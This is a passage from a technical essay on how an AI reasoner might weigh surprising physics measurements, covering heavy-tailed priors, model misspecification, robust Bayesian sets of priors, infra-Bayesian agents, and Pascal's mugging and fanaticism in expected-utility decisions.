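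This is a poor answer, because neither the theory nor the measurement supports a value of 5. The calculated uncertainty of 0.7 is also too small, since it would have been the same if the instrument had read 0, as the theory predicts.

The cause is the shape of the curve's *tails*, the parts far from its centre. The normal curve falls off quickly there. Compared with a value at the centre, a value five widths away is 18 bits less probable, and a value 10 widths away is 72 bits less probable. Two discrepancies of five widths therefore lower the probability by 36 bits, half as many as a single discrepancy of 10 widths, so the calculation divides the conflict equally.

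A *Cauchy* curve has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails, so a value 10 widths out is only 6.7 bits less probable than one at the centre. If either the prior or the error model has Cauchy tails, the most probable solution puts nearly the whole discrepancy in those tails.

| Prior | Errors of the instrument | Estimate after a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 |
| Cauchy | Normal | About 9.8 |
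| Normal | Cauchy | About 0.2 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9 |

Statisticians such as Philip Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan worked out in the 1970s when a conflict between a prior belief and a measurement ends with one overriding the other. If a designer gives the prior heavy tails and the instrument errors thin ones, the AI will believe a surprising reading even when a loose cable caused it. With the tails the other way round, the AI will dismiss the reading even if the theory is wrong. The designer may never have thought of this as a decision about physics, since software often uses the normal curve by default and it makes the mathematics easy.

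Heavy tails on both curves give the most sensible response to a single surprising reading. The two peaks mean that either the theory or the instrument is badly wrong, and that a value in between is less likely than either. The peaks are equal here only because the curves have the same shape. If a fault were initially a billion times more probable than a new law, as in the earlier example, the peak near 0 would contain about a billion times as much probability as the other.

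An AI that expects occasional large errors can still learn. With a normal prior and Cauchy errors, about a dozen readings near 10 would move its estimate most of the way to 10, as long as the AI treats their errors as independent. If all the readings come from one miscalibrated instrument, their errors are not independent, and the AI will be confident in a wrong estimate.

Statisticians have mostly used heavy tails to protect a model against stray data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, describes the traditional Bayesian remedy for outliers as replacing the normal curve with a heavier-tailed one such as Student's t, a family that includes the Cauchy. He also cites work from 2023 that found cases in linear regression where the tails of Student's t were too light for the model to ignore outliers. Ignoring outliers completely would protect an AI's model from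 stray data, but it could also make the AI miss the new physics it is supposed to notice.

### When every hypothesis on the list is wrong

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, but both may have predicted them badly. In an example from Lyons, accepted theory predicts that an experiment will count 1 event, and a new theory predicts 10. If physicists observe 10, the result is 5.2 sigma away from accepted theory, and the likelihood ratio favours the new theory by about a million to one. If the experiment runs ten times as long, the predictions become 10 and 100. If physicists then observe 31 events, the result is 5.3 sigma away from accepted theory, slightly more than before, yet the likelihood ratio favours accepted theory by about 120 million to one.

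Lyons uses this to show that the same number of sigma can accompany strong evidence in either direction. The 31 events also fit neither theory. Accepted theory gave less than one chance in ten million of seeing so many, and the new theory gave less than one in 10¹⁵ of seeing so few. An AI that considered only these two theories would become almost certain of accepted theory, even though that theory predicted only a third as many events as were observed.

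This is *misspecification*, which means that none of the hypotheses the reasoner considers is true. More data will not help. If the true rate stays at 3.1 events for every one that accepted theory predicts, each further run as long as the original adds, on average, about 2.7 bits in favour of accepted theory over its rival. Jewson explains that the influence of a prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. Bayes' rule makes the reasoner ever more confident in whichever available hypothesis is closest to the truth, by a measure based on log loss.

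One response is to give evidence less weight. In the methods Jewson reviews, the reasoner raises each likelihood to a power below 1, called the *learning rate*. A learning rate of one half turns 50 bits of evidence into 25. This guards against overconfidence, but it weakens reliable evidence as much as misleading evidence. If the evidence is consistently misleading, an AI with a learning rate of one half will still reach the wrong conclusion after twice as much data.

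Noticing the problem is better, but it requires a test outside the ordinary comparison of hypotheses. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed one in 2006 for conflicts between prior and data. The reasoner uses the prior and the error model to calculate what readings to expect, then checks how extreme the actual reading is. In the example with two normal curves, the AI should have expected readings within about 1.4 units of 0. The probability of a reading at least 10 units from 0 was less than two in a trillion, which is a clear sign not to trust the estimate of 5.

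Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, explain why such a check should come before any conclusion. When the prior and the data agree, modest changes to the prior hardly affect the result, but when they conflict, the result may depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody considered carefully. Suppose we spread 1% of the AI's prior evenly between −50 and 50. If the reading is 1, this changes the estimate by less than a thousandth of a unit. If the reading is 10, it moves the estimate from 5 to almost 10.

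The check shows that something is wrong but not what. If repeated readings scatter more widely than the error model allows, the error model is wrong. If they cluster around 10, either the prior is wrong or the instrument has a constant offset, and more readings from that instrument cannot distinguish between the two.

Physicists face the same problem with machine-learning systems that they train on simulations and then apply to real data. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to detect when the simulation is wrong. Under its strict definition, a model is misspecified unless some setting of its parameters reproduces the whole process behind the data, including its causes. A model can therefore pass every test and still be misspecified, if it produces the right data by the wrong mechanism.

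They conclude that no single test is enough and recommend using several, then revising the model and testing again. Researchers can check how well the model fits, compare separate parts of the data, and run closure tests, which analyse simulated data whose true answer is known. A closure test can reveal a mistake in the analysis, but if the same flawed simulation produced both the training data and the test data, the analysis will pass. Researchers should also look for events that happen at the wrong rate, or where the model says they should not happen at all. Rarity alone is not a warning sign, since mergers of black holes are rare but detectors record them about as often as theory predicts.

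Even a reliable warning leaves open whether the law or the measurement should give way. In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars looked too faint for a universe whose expansion was slowing down. They considered many possible errors, including dust dimming the light, but the effect remained and became the main evidence for dark energy. In 2014 the BICEP2 team, using a telescope at the South Pole, announced a signal of gravitational waves from the early universe. Dust in our own galaxy turned out to explain the signal. In both cases the result was highly significant and dust was a possible explanation, and only separate evidence about the dust could settle the matter.

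Cruz-Martinez and colleagues want an analysis to absorb the discrepancies that researchers do not care about while remaining sensitive to those they do, so someone must decide in advance which discrepancies matter. Suppose engineers assume that all differences between simulated and real detector signals come from imperfect simulation, and they train an AI to disregard them. If a new particle shows up only as such a difference, the AI will disregard it too. Physicists made the same mistake without AI when they blamed Cox's lopsided electron counts on his apparatus.

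## What does reasoning with many priors at once gain and cost?

Nobody can say with confidence whether a strange law of physics deserves a prior of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹², yet the choice can determine whether an AI ever acts on an anomaly. Instead of choosing one, the AI can hold a *set of priors*, update each by Bayes' rule, and report the range of posteriors. The wider the range, the more the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

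Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) traces it to the early 1950s, though most of the work dates from the 1980s and early 1990s. James Berger, one of its main advocates, argued in 1984 that nobody can state a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. Even Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal opinions, wrote that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable" and that one should find out what happens when the opinion changes a little.

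### Leaving one part in a thousand open

Berger and Mark Berliner studied a particularly simple set of priors, the *contamination class*, in 1986. The designer picks a base prior and a small number ε, and the set contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × base prior + ε × any other prior

Suppose the base prior for a new law is 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻³. The lowest prior in the set is then about 10⁻⁹. The highest is about 0.001, because it puts all of the free 0.1% on the new law, and evidence moves both ends of this range.

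| Evidence for the new law | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| 10³ to 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 |
| 10⁶ to 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 10⁹ to 1 | 0.5 | 0.999999 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999999 |

If the evidence favors the law by a million to one, the law is almost certainly false under one prior in the set and almost certainly true under another, so the natural response is to investigate. If the evidence favors it by a trillion to one, every prior in the set gives the law a probability of at least about 0.999, and the disagreement no longer matters.

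The two ends of the range depend on different choices. The top reaches even odds when the evidence is about 1/ε to 1, so ε sets how soon the AI starts to take a strange law seriously. This takes evidence of a million to one if ε is one in a million, but only nine to one if ε is 10%. The bottom hardly depends on ε when ε is small. It reaches even odds at about a billion to one in both cases, because the base prior is 10⁻⁹. A designer can therefore make an AI quick to notice a possible new law but still hard to convince, which a single prior does not allow.

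These figures apply when accepted physics and the new law are the only two hypotheses. If the free 0.1% can go to any hypothesis, one prior in the set assigns all of it to an undetected fault that would produce the same data as the new law. The lowest posterior for the new law then cannot rise above about 10⁻⁶ without independent replications.

### Sets that learn nothing

A designer who wanted to be fair to every opinion might allow any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Every prior in this set obeys Cromwell's rule, and each of them learns from evidence, but the set as a whole learns nothing. Take evidence of a trillion to one in favour of the new law. A reasoner who started at 10⁻¹⁴ now gives the law about 1%, and one who started at 10⁻²⁰ gives it about one in 100 million. For any posterior one cares to name, some prior in the set leads to it:

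required prior odds = chosen posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio

The range therefore runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the evidence, and no finite amount of evidence can narrow it. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

The statistician Peter Walley, who built a general theory of such sets, proposed a way around the problem for repeated trials. In his 1996 model, every prior carries the same weight as a fixed number of observations, s, so enough real trials will outweigh any prior in the set. After k successes in n trials, the probability of another success lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before the first trial, and ten successes in a row narrow it to between 0.83 and 1.

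The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2010 that we should expect inertia from complete ignorance, since learning requires some earlier view of how data should change one's beliefs. Aron Vallinder replied in 2018 that the problem extends well beyond complete ignorance. Many philosophers favour sets of priors because a set can include every opinion that the evidence permits, and Vallinder argued that it is hard to exclude the stubborn priors without giving up this reason for using a set. For an AI, giving up that reason seems better than keeping the stubborn priors. The designer still has to justify a smallest prior, because the contamination class can learn only because its base prior stops the range from extending below about 10⁻⁹.

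A set of priors can also make a reasoner less certain after an observation, whatever the result, which statisticians call *dilation*. Suppose an electron's spin is equally likely to point up or down, and a detector reports which. Someone may have wired the detector backwards, and the AI's priors give that a probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the reading, every prior gives the spin a 0.5 probability of being up. If the detector then shows "up", the spin is up only if the wiring is right, so the probability that it is up now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A reading of "down" widens the range just as much.

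This is less absurd than it sounds, because the reading links a question that the AI could answer precisely to one that it can't. Testing the detector on one electron of known spin would settle both. Until then, dilation can distort decisions. Suppose the AI can pay 0.4 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the spin is up. Before the reading, the ticket is worth 0.1 more than its price on every prior. After either reading, it is worth 0.3 less than its price on the worst prior. An AI that judges by the worst prior would buy the ticket before the reading but refuse it afterwards, and would even pay a little to avoid the reading.

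### When tiny changes reverse the answer

In the contamination example, the priors vary but the predictions of the two laws stay fixed. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves that if the predictions may also vary, even very slightly, the range of posteriors can become as wide as possible.

Their first theorem starts from a statistical model and allows every model within some small distance of it. One measure of distance they use is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. The main assumption is that the original model's probability for any interval of readings approaches zero as the interval narrows, which is true of most models of continuous quantities. If the instrument is precise enough, the posterior answers cover everything that the original prior allowed, for any data and any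 amount of it. If the original prior also obeys Cromwell's rule, the answers cover everything the model can express.

Total variation distance limits how much two models' probabilities for the same event can differ, but Bayes' rule uses the ratio of those probabilities. Two models whose probabilities differ by at most one in a million for every event can still assign probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸ to the same precise reading, a likelihood ratio of a billion.

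Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a statistician who wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of values between 0 and 1 from a single reading of 0.5. One model's hypotheses range from distributions concentrated near 0 to distributions concentrated near 1. A second model is identical except that, under 99.9% of its hypotheses, a reading in a tiny window around 0.5 is a billion times less probable. The remaining hypotheses are those that favour values closest to 1. Before the reading, both models give an average of about 0.5. Afterwards, the first still gives 0.5, but the second gives almost 1.

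A second theorem covers sets of priors that share finitely many features but can differ in every other way. Suppose every prior in the set makes all values of the average between 0 and 1 equally likely, so each starts with an estimate of 0.5. After one reading precise to a billionth, whatever its value, some prior in the set gives an estimate above 0.99. Requiring the priors to share more features helps if the precision stays the same, but the problem returns with a precise enough instrument.

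Owhadi and colleagues argue that robust Bayesian analysis always looks for the worst prior after seeing the data, so objecting that nobody would use a model with a hole exactly where the reading is about to fall would dismiss the whole method. They also tried excluding models that make the data too improbable. Before any data, the highest probability that any prior in this example gives to a value above 0.75 is 0.5. If every model must give the data the same probability, that maximum stays at 0.5, but nothing can be learned. If the data's probability may differ from a reference value by a factor of two, the maximum rises to 0.8, and with a factor of ten it rises to 0.99. A 10% tolerance on each reading raises it above 0.99 after 25 readings.

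The objection has more force for an AI than this reply allows, because a designer fixes the AI's model before the data arrive. Owhadi and colleagues say that robustness could be measured not only by worst-case ranges but also by how often two priors would disagree over the data that might turn up. But Owhadi and Scovel (2016), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, find instability by that standard too. A prior that excludes the truth is within a millionth, in total variation, of one that reserves a millionth for it, yet with enough data only the second converges on the truth. In this case the instability is welcome, because reserving a little probability for new physics is supposed to make this difference.

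Inference is still robust in simpler settings. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads on all ten tosses, the probability that it is the biased one is about 0.91. Someone who wrongly believed that there were 100 coins would get almost the same answer. An AI that compares a short list of laws, each with fixed predictions about readings of limited precision, is in a similar position. The theorems are more worrying for an AI with a very flexible model of continuous data, and Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarse models may be safer when information is limited.

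Another way to exclude the strange models is to measure distance by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions assign. Owhadi and Scovel report that, for a fixed amount of data, posteriors are robust to changes in the prior that are small by this measure. Watson and Holmes use the same measure in their method, which lets the posterior move a fixed distance in the direction that would most harm the decision.

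Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* that this check can give a false impression of robustness. As data accumulate, the posterior becomes so narrow that a fixed divergence allows hardly any movement, even if the model is badly wrong. For a normal curve, a divergence of one half lets the centre shift by one standard deviation. The OPERA team's standard deviation was about 10 nanoseconds, so at that divergence the check would have allowed for an error of about 10 nanoseconds when the real one was 60. Designers therefore need some idea of how large an unknown error could be before they can choose the divergence.

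### Choosing an action from a range

A range of probabilities does not determine an action. Suppose an AI that runs a laboratory has evidence that favors the new law by a million to one, so its posteriors range from 0.001 to 0.999. It can ignore the anomaly, spend 1 unit on an experiment that will settle the question, or rebuild its equipment around the new law at once. Using the law gains 100 units if the law is true, and rebuilding for a false law loses 100.

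| Option | Value if the law is true | Value if it is false | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiment, then decide | 99 | −1 | −0.9 | 98.9 |
| Rebuild now | 100 | −100 | −99.8 | 99.8 |

The worst-case rule compares the lowest expected value each option has under any of the priors, and picks the option for which that value is highest. Here, that option is to ignore the anomaly. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule a foundation in 1989, partly to explain why people prefer to bet on an urn that holds 50 red and 50 blue balls over one with an unknown mixture. It is less pessimistic than the rule Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, which ranks options only by their worst outcome, however improbable. Watson and Holmes criticise Wald's rule for treating every situation with extreme pessimism.

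Under a best-case rule, the most favourable prior would be enough to justify rebuilding at once. A more cautious rule ranks one option above another only if it is better on every prior in the set. Experimenting beats ignoring the anomaly only if the law's probability is above 1%, and rebuilding beats experimenting only if it is above 99%. The range includes probabilities below 1% and above 99%, so the cautious rule permits all three options.

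None of the three rules singles out the experiment, although such a wide range seemed to call for one. The rules disagree only at intermediate levels of evidence. They all lead to ignoring the new law before any evidence, when no prior exceeds about 0.001, and they all lead to rebuilding after evidence of a trillion to one.

The worst-case rule does choose the experiment if each option is scored by how much the AI loses by not having known the truth. Ignoring a true law then loses 100, rebuilding for a false one loses 100, and the experiment loses 1 either way. The worst expected losses are 99.9, 99.9 and 1. This change of scoring subtracts 100 from every option if the law is true and nothing if it is false. It would not affect a decision made with a single prior, because it lowers all the expected values equally, but it reverses the decision made with a set of priors. Whoever writes the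 scoring therefore has more influence than they may realize.

The list of possible outcomes matters even more. Suppose someone adds a version of the new law that predicts the anomaly as well as the harmless version does, but under which the experiment destroys the laboratory, a loss of 10,000. One prior in the set gives the dangerous version the entire free 0.1%, and evidence of a million to one then raises its probability on that prior to 0.999. The lowest expected value of the experiment falls from −0.9 to about −9,990, so the AI won't run it under either way of scoring, and strong evidence for the new law has made it less willing to test that law. If someone instead adds a version in which not running the experiment destroys the laboratory, the AI will insist on running it.

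An AI that judges by the worst case is therefore only as sensible as its list of bad outcomes. A single prior weights a far-fetched disaster by its probability, but a contamination class can give it the full weight ε even if nobody has any reason to believe in it. Statisticians usually restrict the free part of the prior to avoid this kind of problem, for instance to distributions with a single peak, but no such mathematical condition separates reasonable fears about an experiment from silly ones.

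### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The priors so far have all been over complete laws, and the true law may not be among them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property. An agent can learn the pattern and use it even if no computer could reproduce the process that generates the other bits.

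Dai's alien box fits this scheme quite well. No program can list all the box's correct answers, but an agent could hold the hypothesis that the box never outputs "runs for ever" for a program that someone later watches stop. This hypothesis is easy to express and does not specify the box's individual answers. It is weaker than the belief that the box is always right, since nobody can watch a program run for ever.

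Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that no model an AI can run will describe the real world exactly, because the world contains the AI itself and other agents at least as complex. A commenter doubted that this matters, since a learner can sometimes tell which of two functions produced its data without being able to compute either in general. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a hypothesis space simple enough to learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

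Gelb illustrates the danger with a bet. An opponent, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes he will be right half the time and expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega predicts Bob's answers well enough to pick a question he will get wrong, unless he would get both right. That happens only a quarter of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Every bet would lose money on average under some way of choosing, so she declines.

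A Bayesian who had considered that Omega might cheat would also decline, but Ingrid can decline without having thought of the particular trick. The drawback is that she would also turn down an honest Omega, unless she had another hypothesis that limited what Omega could do.

The theory also repairs the inconsistency that dilation caused. When an infra-Bayesian agent updates, it records the value that each distribution assigns to the outcomes that did not happen. In the electron example, suppose the agent had planned to buy the ticket whatever the detector showed. After seeing "up", it would remember what its plan would have earned after "down". On priors where the ticket now looks bad, it would have done well after "down", and the two values add up to 0.1 on every prior. The agent therefore buys the ticket as planned and has no reason to avoid looking at the detector.

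### What the theorems guarantee

The main results concern agents that make a long series of choices. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each hypothesis gives a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes for each action. The actual distribution may be any in the set, and it may change every round and depend on the agent's past behaviour. A household robot, for example, could use ordinary probabilities for how objects move and a set of distributions for how people behave.

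Let V be the highest average reward that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis but not Nature's choices. After T rounds, the agent's *regret* is

regret = T × V − total expected reward

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does at least about as well as a true partial hypothesis can guarantee. When several partial hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the most useful one allows. It doesn't need to learn everything about the world to get this guarantee.

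*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved upper and lower limits on regret for an important class of these problems. Appel and Kosoy then found a general condition that determines when an agent can keep its regret below T raised to some fixed power less than 1. Their upper and lower limits don't match exactly, and their method can require far too much computation to be practical.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient method for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. The agent keeps a region of outcomes that its observations support, chooses the action with the best worst case inside that region, and enlarges the region when averaged results fall outside it. In the simplest version, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.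 A refined version reduces this to about the square root of T, which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the refinement reduces regret from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P equals NP.

The first working infra-Bayesian agent is much more modest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on two slot-machine arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and guarded against the worse case. The Bayesian agents below always chose the arm with the higher expected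 reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a very bad prior caused, but an agent with a good prior did as well in the risky worlds and far better in the safe ones. Aryal and colleagues also describe a case that looks a lot like belief inertia. An agent knows that one arm gives a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and that the rates may change every round. It always plays the second arm, however often the first one does better. They consider this correct because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. This would be a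 poor way to treat an anomaly in physics, where no adversary changes the laws to mislead the experimenter. The agent's regret also still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and it handles only small, finite problems.

No one has proved that an infra-Bayesian agent could discover new physics. The guarantees hold only if at least one of the agent's hypotheses makes only true claims, even if it describes the world incompletely. If every hypothesis includes conservation of energy and energy is not conserved, the guarantees don't apply. Allowing partial hypotheses makes it much easier to include a true one, but by the diagonal argument, no program can learn every pattern that a computer could generate.

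The theorems also do not remove the need for a prior. Kosoy and her colleagues treat all the hypotheses in a limited class alike, but a very broad class would need weights. If an agent's regret, averaged over its hypotheses by weight, is at most R, and no regret is negative, then its regret on a hypothesis with weight w can be as large as R/w. For a strange law with a weight of 10⁻¹², that is a trillion times R, so the agent could ignore the law for a very long time and still keep its average regret within R.

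## How can far-fetched possibilities take over an AI's decisions?

An agent that would otherwise ignore a very improbable law may devote all its effort to it if the law promises a large enough payoff. The reason lies in *expected utility*, the usual standard for choosing under uncertainty. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own goals. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

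expected utility = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + …

If an AI weights the value of each outcome by its probability, a 1% chance of 300 units is worth three times as much as 1 unit for certain. This works well for everyday decisions, but it breaks down when some outcomes are astronomically improbable and their stakes are large enough to outweigh that improbability.

### Stakes that outgrow their improbability

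Under the universal prior, a k-bit hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−k), but the stakes it describes can grow much faster with k than its weight shrinks. For example, a k-bit hypothesis might describe stakes of 2^(2^k) units.

| Length in bits | Weight | Stakes | Weight × stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | About 4 billion | About 134 million |
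| 10 | 1/1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^1014, or about 10³⁰⁵ |

Each hypothesis adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the stakes grew by only 50% with each extra bit, each hypothesis would add three-quarters as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

A ten-bit program is too short to describe a world worth 2^1024 units, but a longer program can still describe a payoff large enough to outweigh its low probability. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a being with unlimited power, and 50 more to describe its offer to save a *googolplex* (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of lives. This 1,050-bit hypothesis has a weight of about 10⁻³¹⁶. Multiplying the number of lives by that weight removes only 316 of the zeros.

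### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, turned this into a story in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. The mugger's number is larger still, yet a short program can compute it. A person would instinctively dismiss the threat, but an AI that maximizes expected utility would pay if its calculation favoured paying.

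The name refers to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief. People often reply that other possible gods might reward unbelief, so the infinities cancel out. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that they do, because the mugger is equally likely to kill the people whether or not you pay. Another answered that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. With stakes this large, a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ between the two probabilities would be enough to determine which choice has the higher expected value.

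The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a better-known version in 2009. In it, a mugger asks Pascal how likely he is to keep an extravagant promise, and Pascal says one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers a quintillion days of happy life in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal's expected gain from accepting is about 100 days.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that these numbers are too small to show the problem. He would give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below one in a quintillion. Even an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives might fail to persuade him if a full description of the mugger's world took more than 332 bits. Offsetting a googolplex lives in this way would take a description of about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

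Yudkowsky also regrets that people use "Pascal's mugging" for feeling pressured by any high-stakes appeal, whatever its probability. His point was that an agent's expected utility can be a sum that fails to converge. When the agent predicts its next observation, it averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so the contributions of longer programs shrink along with their weights. Utility has no such limit unless the designer sets one. An agent can therefore predict very well with a prior and still get no usable answer from it about what to do.

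### A theorem about open-minded agents

Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that this failure is general. He considers an agent facing an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent knows the outputs for finitely many inputs and must judge an input it has not tried. De Blanc assumes that the agent considers every computable function that fits what it knows, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on each function's probability. He also assumes that the size of the agent's utility, positive or negative, is at least as great as some computable function that grows without limit. The expected utility of every untried input is then undefined.

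The proof uses a quantity B(n), defined as the largest output that any of the first n programs produces when run on the untried input. B(n) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many n. The agent's probabilities can shrink only as fast as their computable bound allows, so infinitely many hypotheses have a utility whose magnitude is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each of these hypotheses changes the expected-utility sum by at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

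De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. The new condition is that, for any number, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees utility above that number. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is always undefined, and the agent cannot rank its options.

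More evidence does not help, because however much the agent has observed, some programs reproduce all of it and then deliver enormous utility. Data that a program predicted perfectly cannot lower that program's probability. The problem arises partly because the universal prior gives every computable world a positive probability, which is also what makes it attractive for learning new physics. De Blanc notes that a smaller set of hypotheses might avoid the divergence, though he thinks the simplest remedy may be to put a limit on utility.

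He thinks the most questionable of his assumptions is that utility depends only on perceptions, as if a person cared about seeing their family but not about the family itself. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares about the outside world, but far-fetched possibilities could still take over its decisions, depending on its utility function.

A working AI can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it would never face the infinite sum. Its total would be finite, but the most extreme stakes could still dominate it. Suppose ordinary considerations favour some action by 1,000 units. The AI then thinks of a possibility, with probability 10⁻³⁰, that the action would lose 10⁴⁰ units, so the action now looks about 10 billion units worse than doing nothing. Next it thinks of a possibility, with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, that the action would gain 10⁷⁰ units. The action looks excellent again,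 so the AI's choice depends on which possibility it happened to think of last.

### No mugger required

Accepted physics limits the stakes. The visible universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a prior of −266 bits is enough to offset that number. Yudkowsky therefore expects no such paradox from ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe. But a hypothesis about unknown physics can remove the limit. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy. A colleague then works out that the equations would let our descendants create a googolplex of people. Nobody in this example has made a threat or a promise, and the equations fit the data.

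Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) gives a case in which the physics is merely possible. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria and will certainly save one life. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter in which an electron and its antiparticle orbit each other, and which will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers might run happy minds for ever. Harris's *Summary: In defence of fanaticism* calls a project of this kind "probably physically impossible". But if the donation has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, and success would create 10¹⁰¹ happy lives, each worth as much as the life saved, the research has ten times the expected value of the bednets.

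The same reasoning can lead a whole civilization to use up its resources. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine our descendants at the limits of technology. They are almost certain, correctly, that no one can ever achieve an infinite payoff. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for an infinite payoff. If they prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good, they will devote nearly everything to the search. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but only complete certainty would stop them, and Cromwell's rule forbids complete certainty about physics.

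### The devil's tickets

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that any rule that replaces expected utility has serious drawbacks too. In their story you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

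There are three ways to respond, and each leads to trouble.

| Response | What the agent does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | Gives up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite one | It chases fantastic long shots |
| Timidity | Sometimes refuses any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability | It rejects some excellent trades |
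| Intransitivity | Prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C | Its preferences do not form a consistent ranking |

An agent that prefers each ticket to the one before it, but also prefers the first ticket to the final one, could keep trading through the same tickets, paying a little at each step. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set intransitivity aside and concentrate on the other two options.

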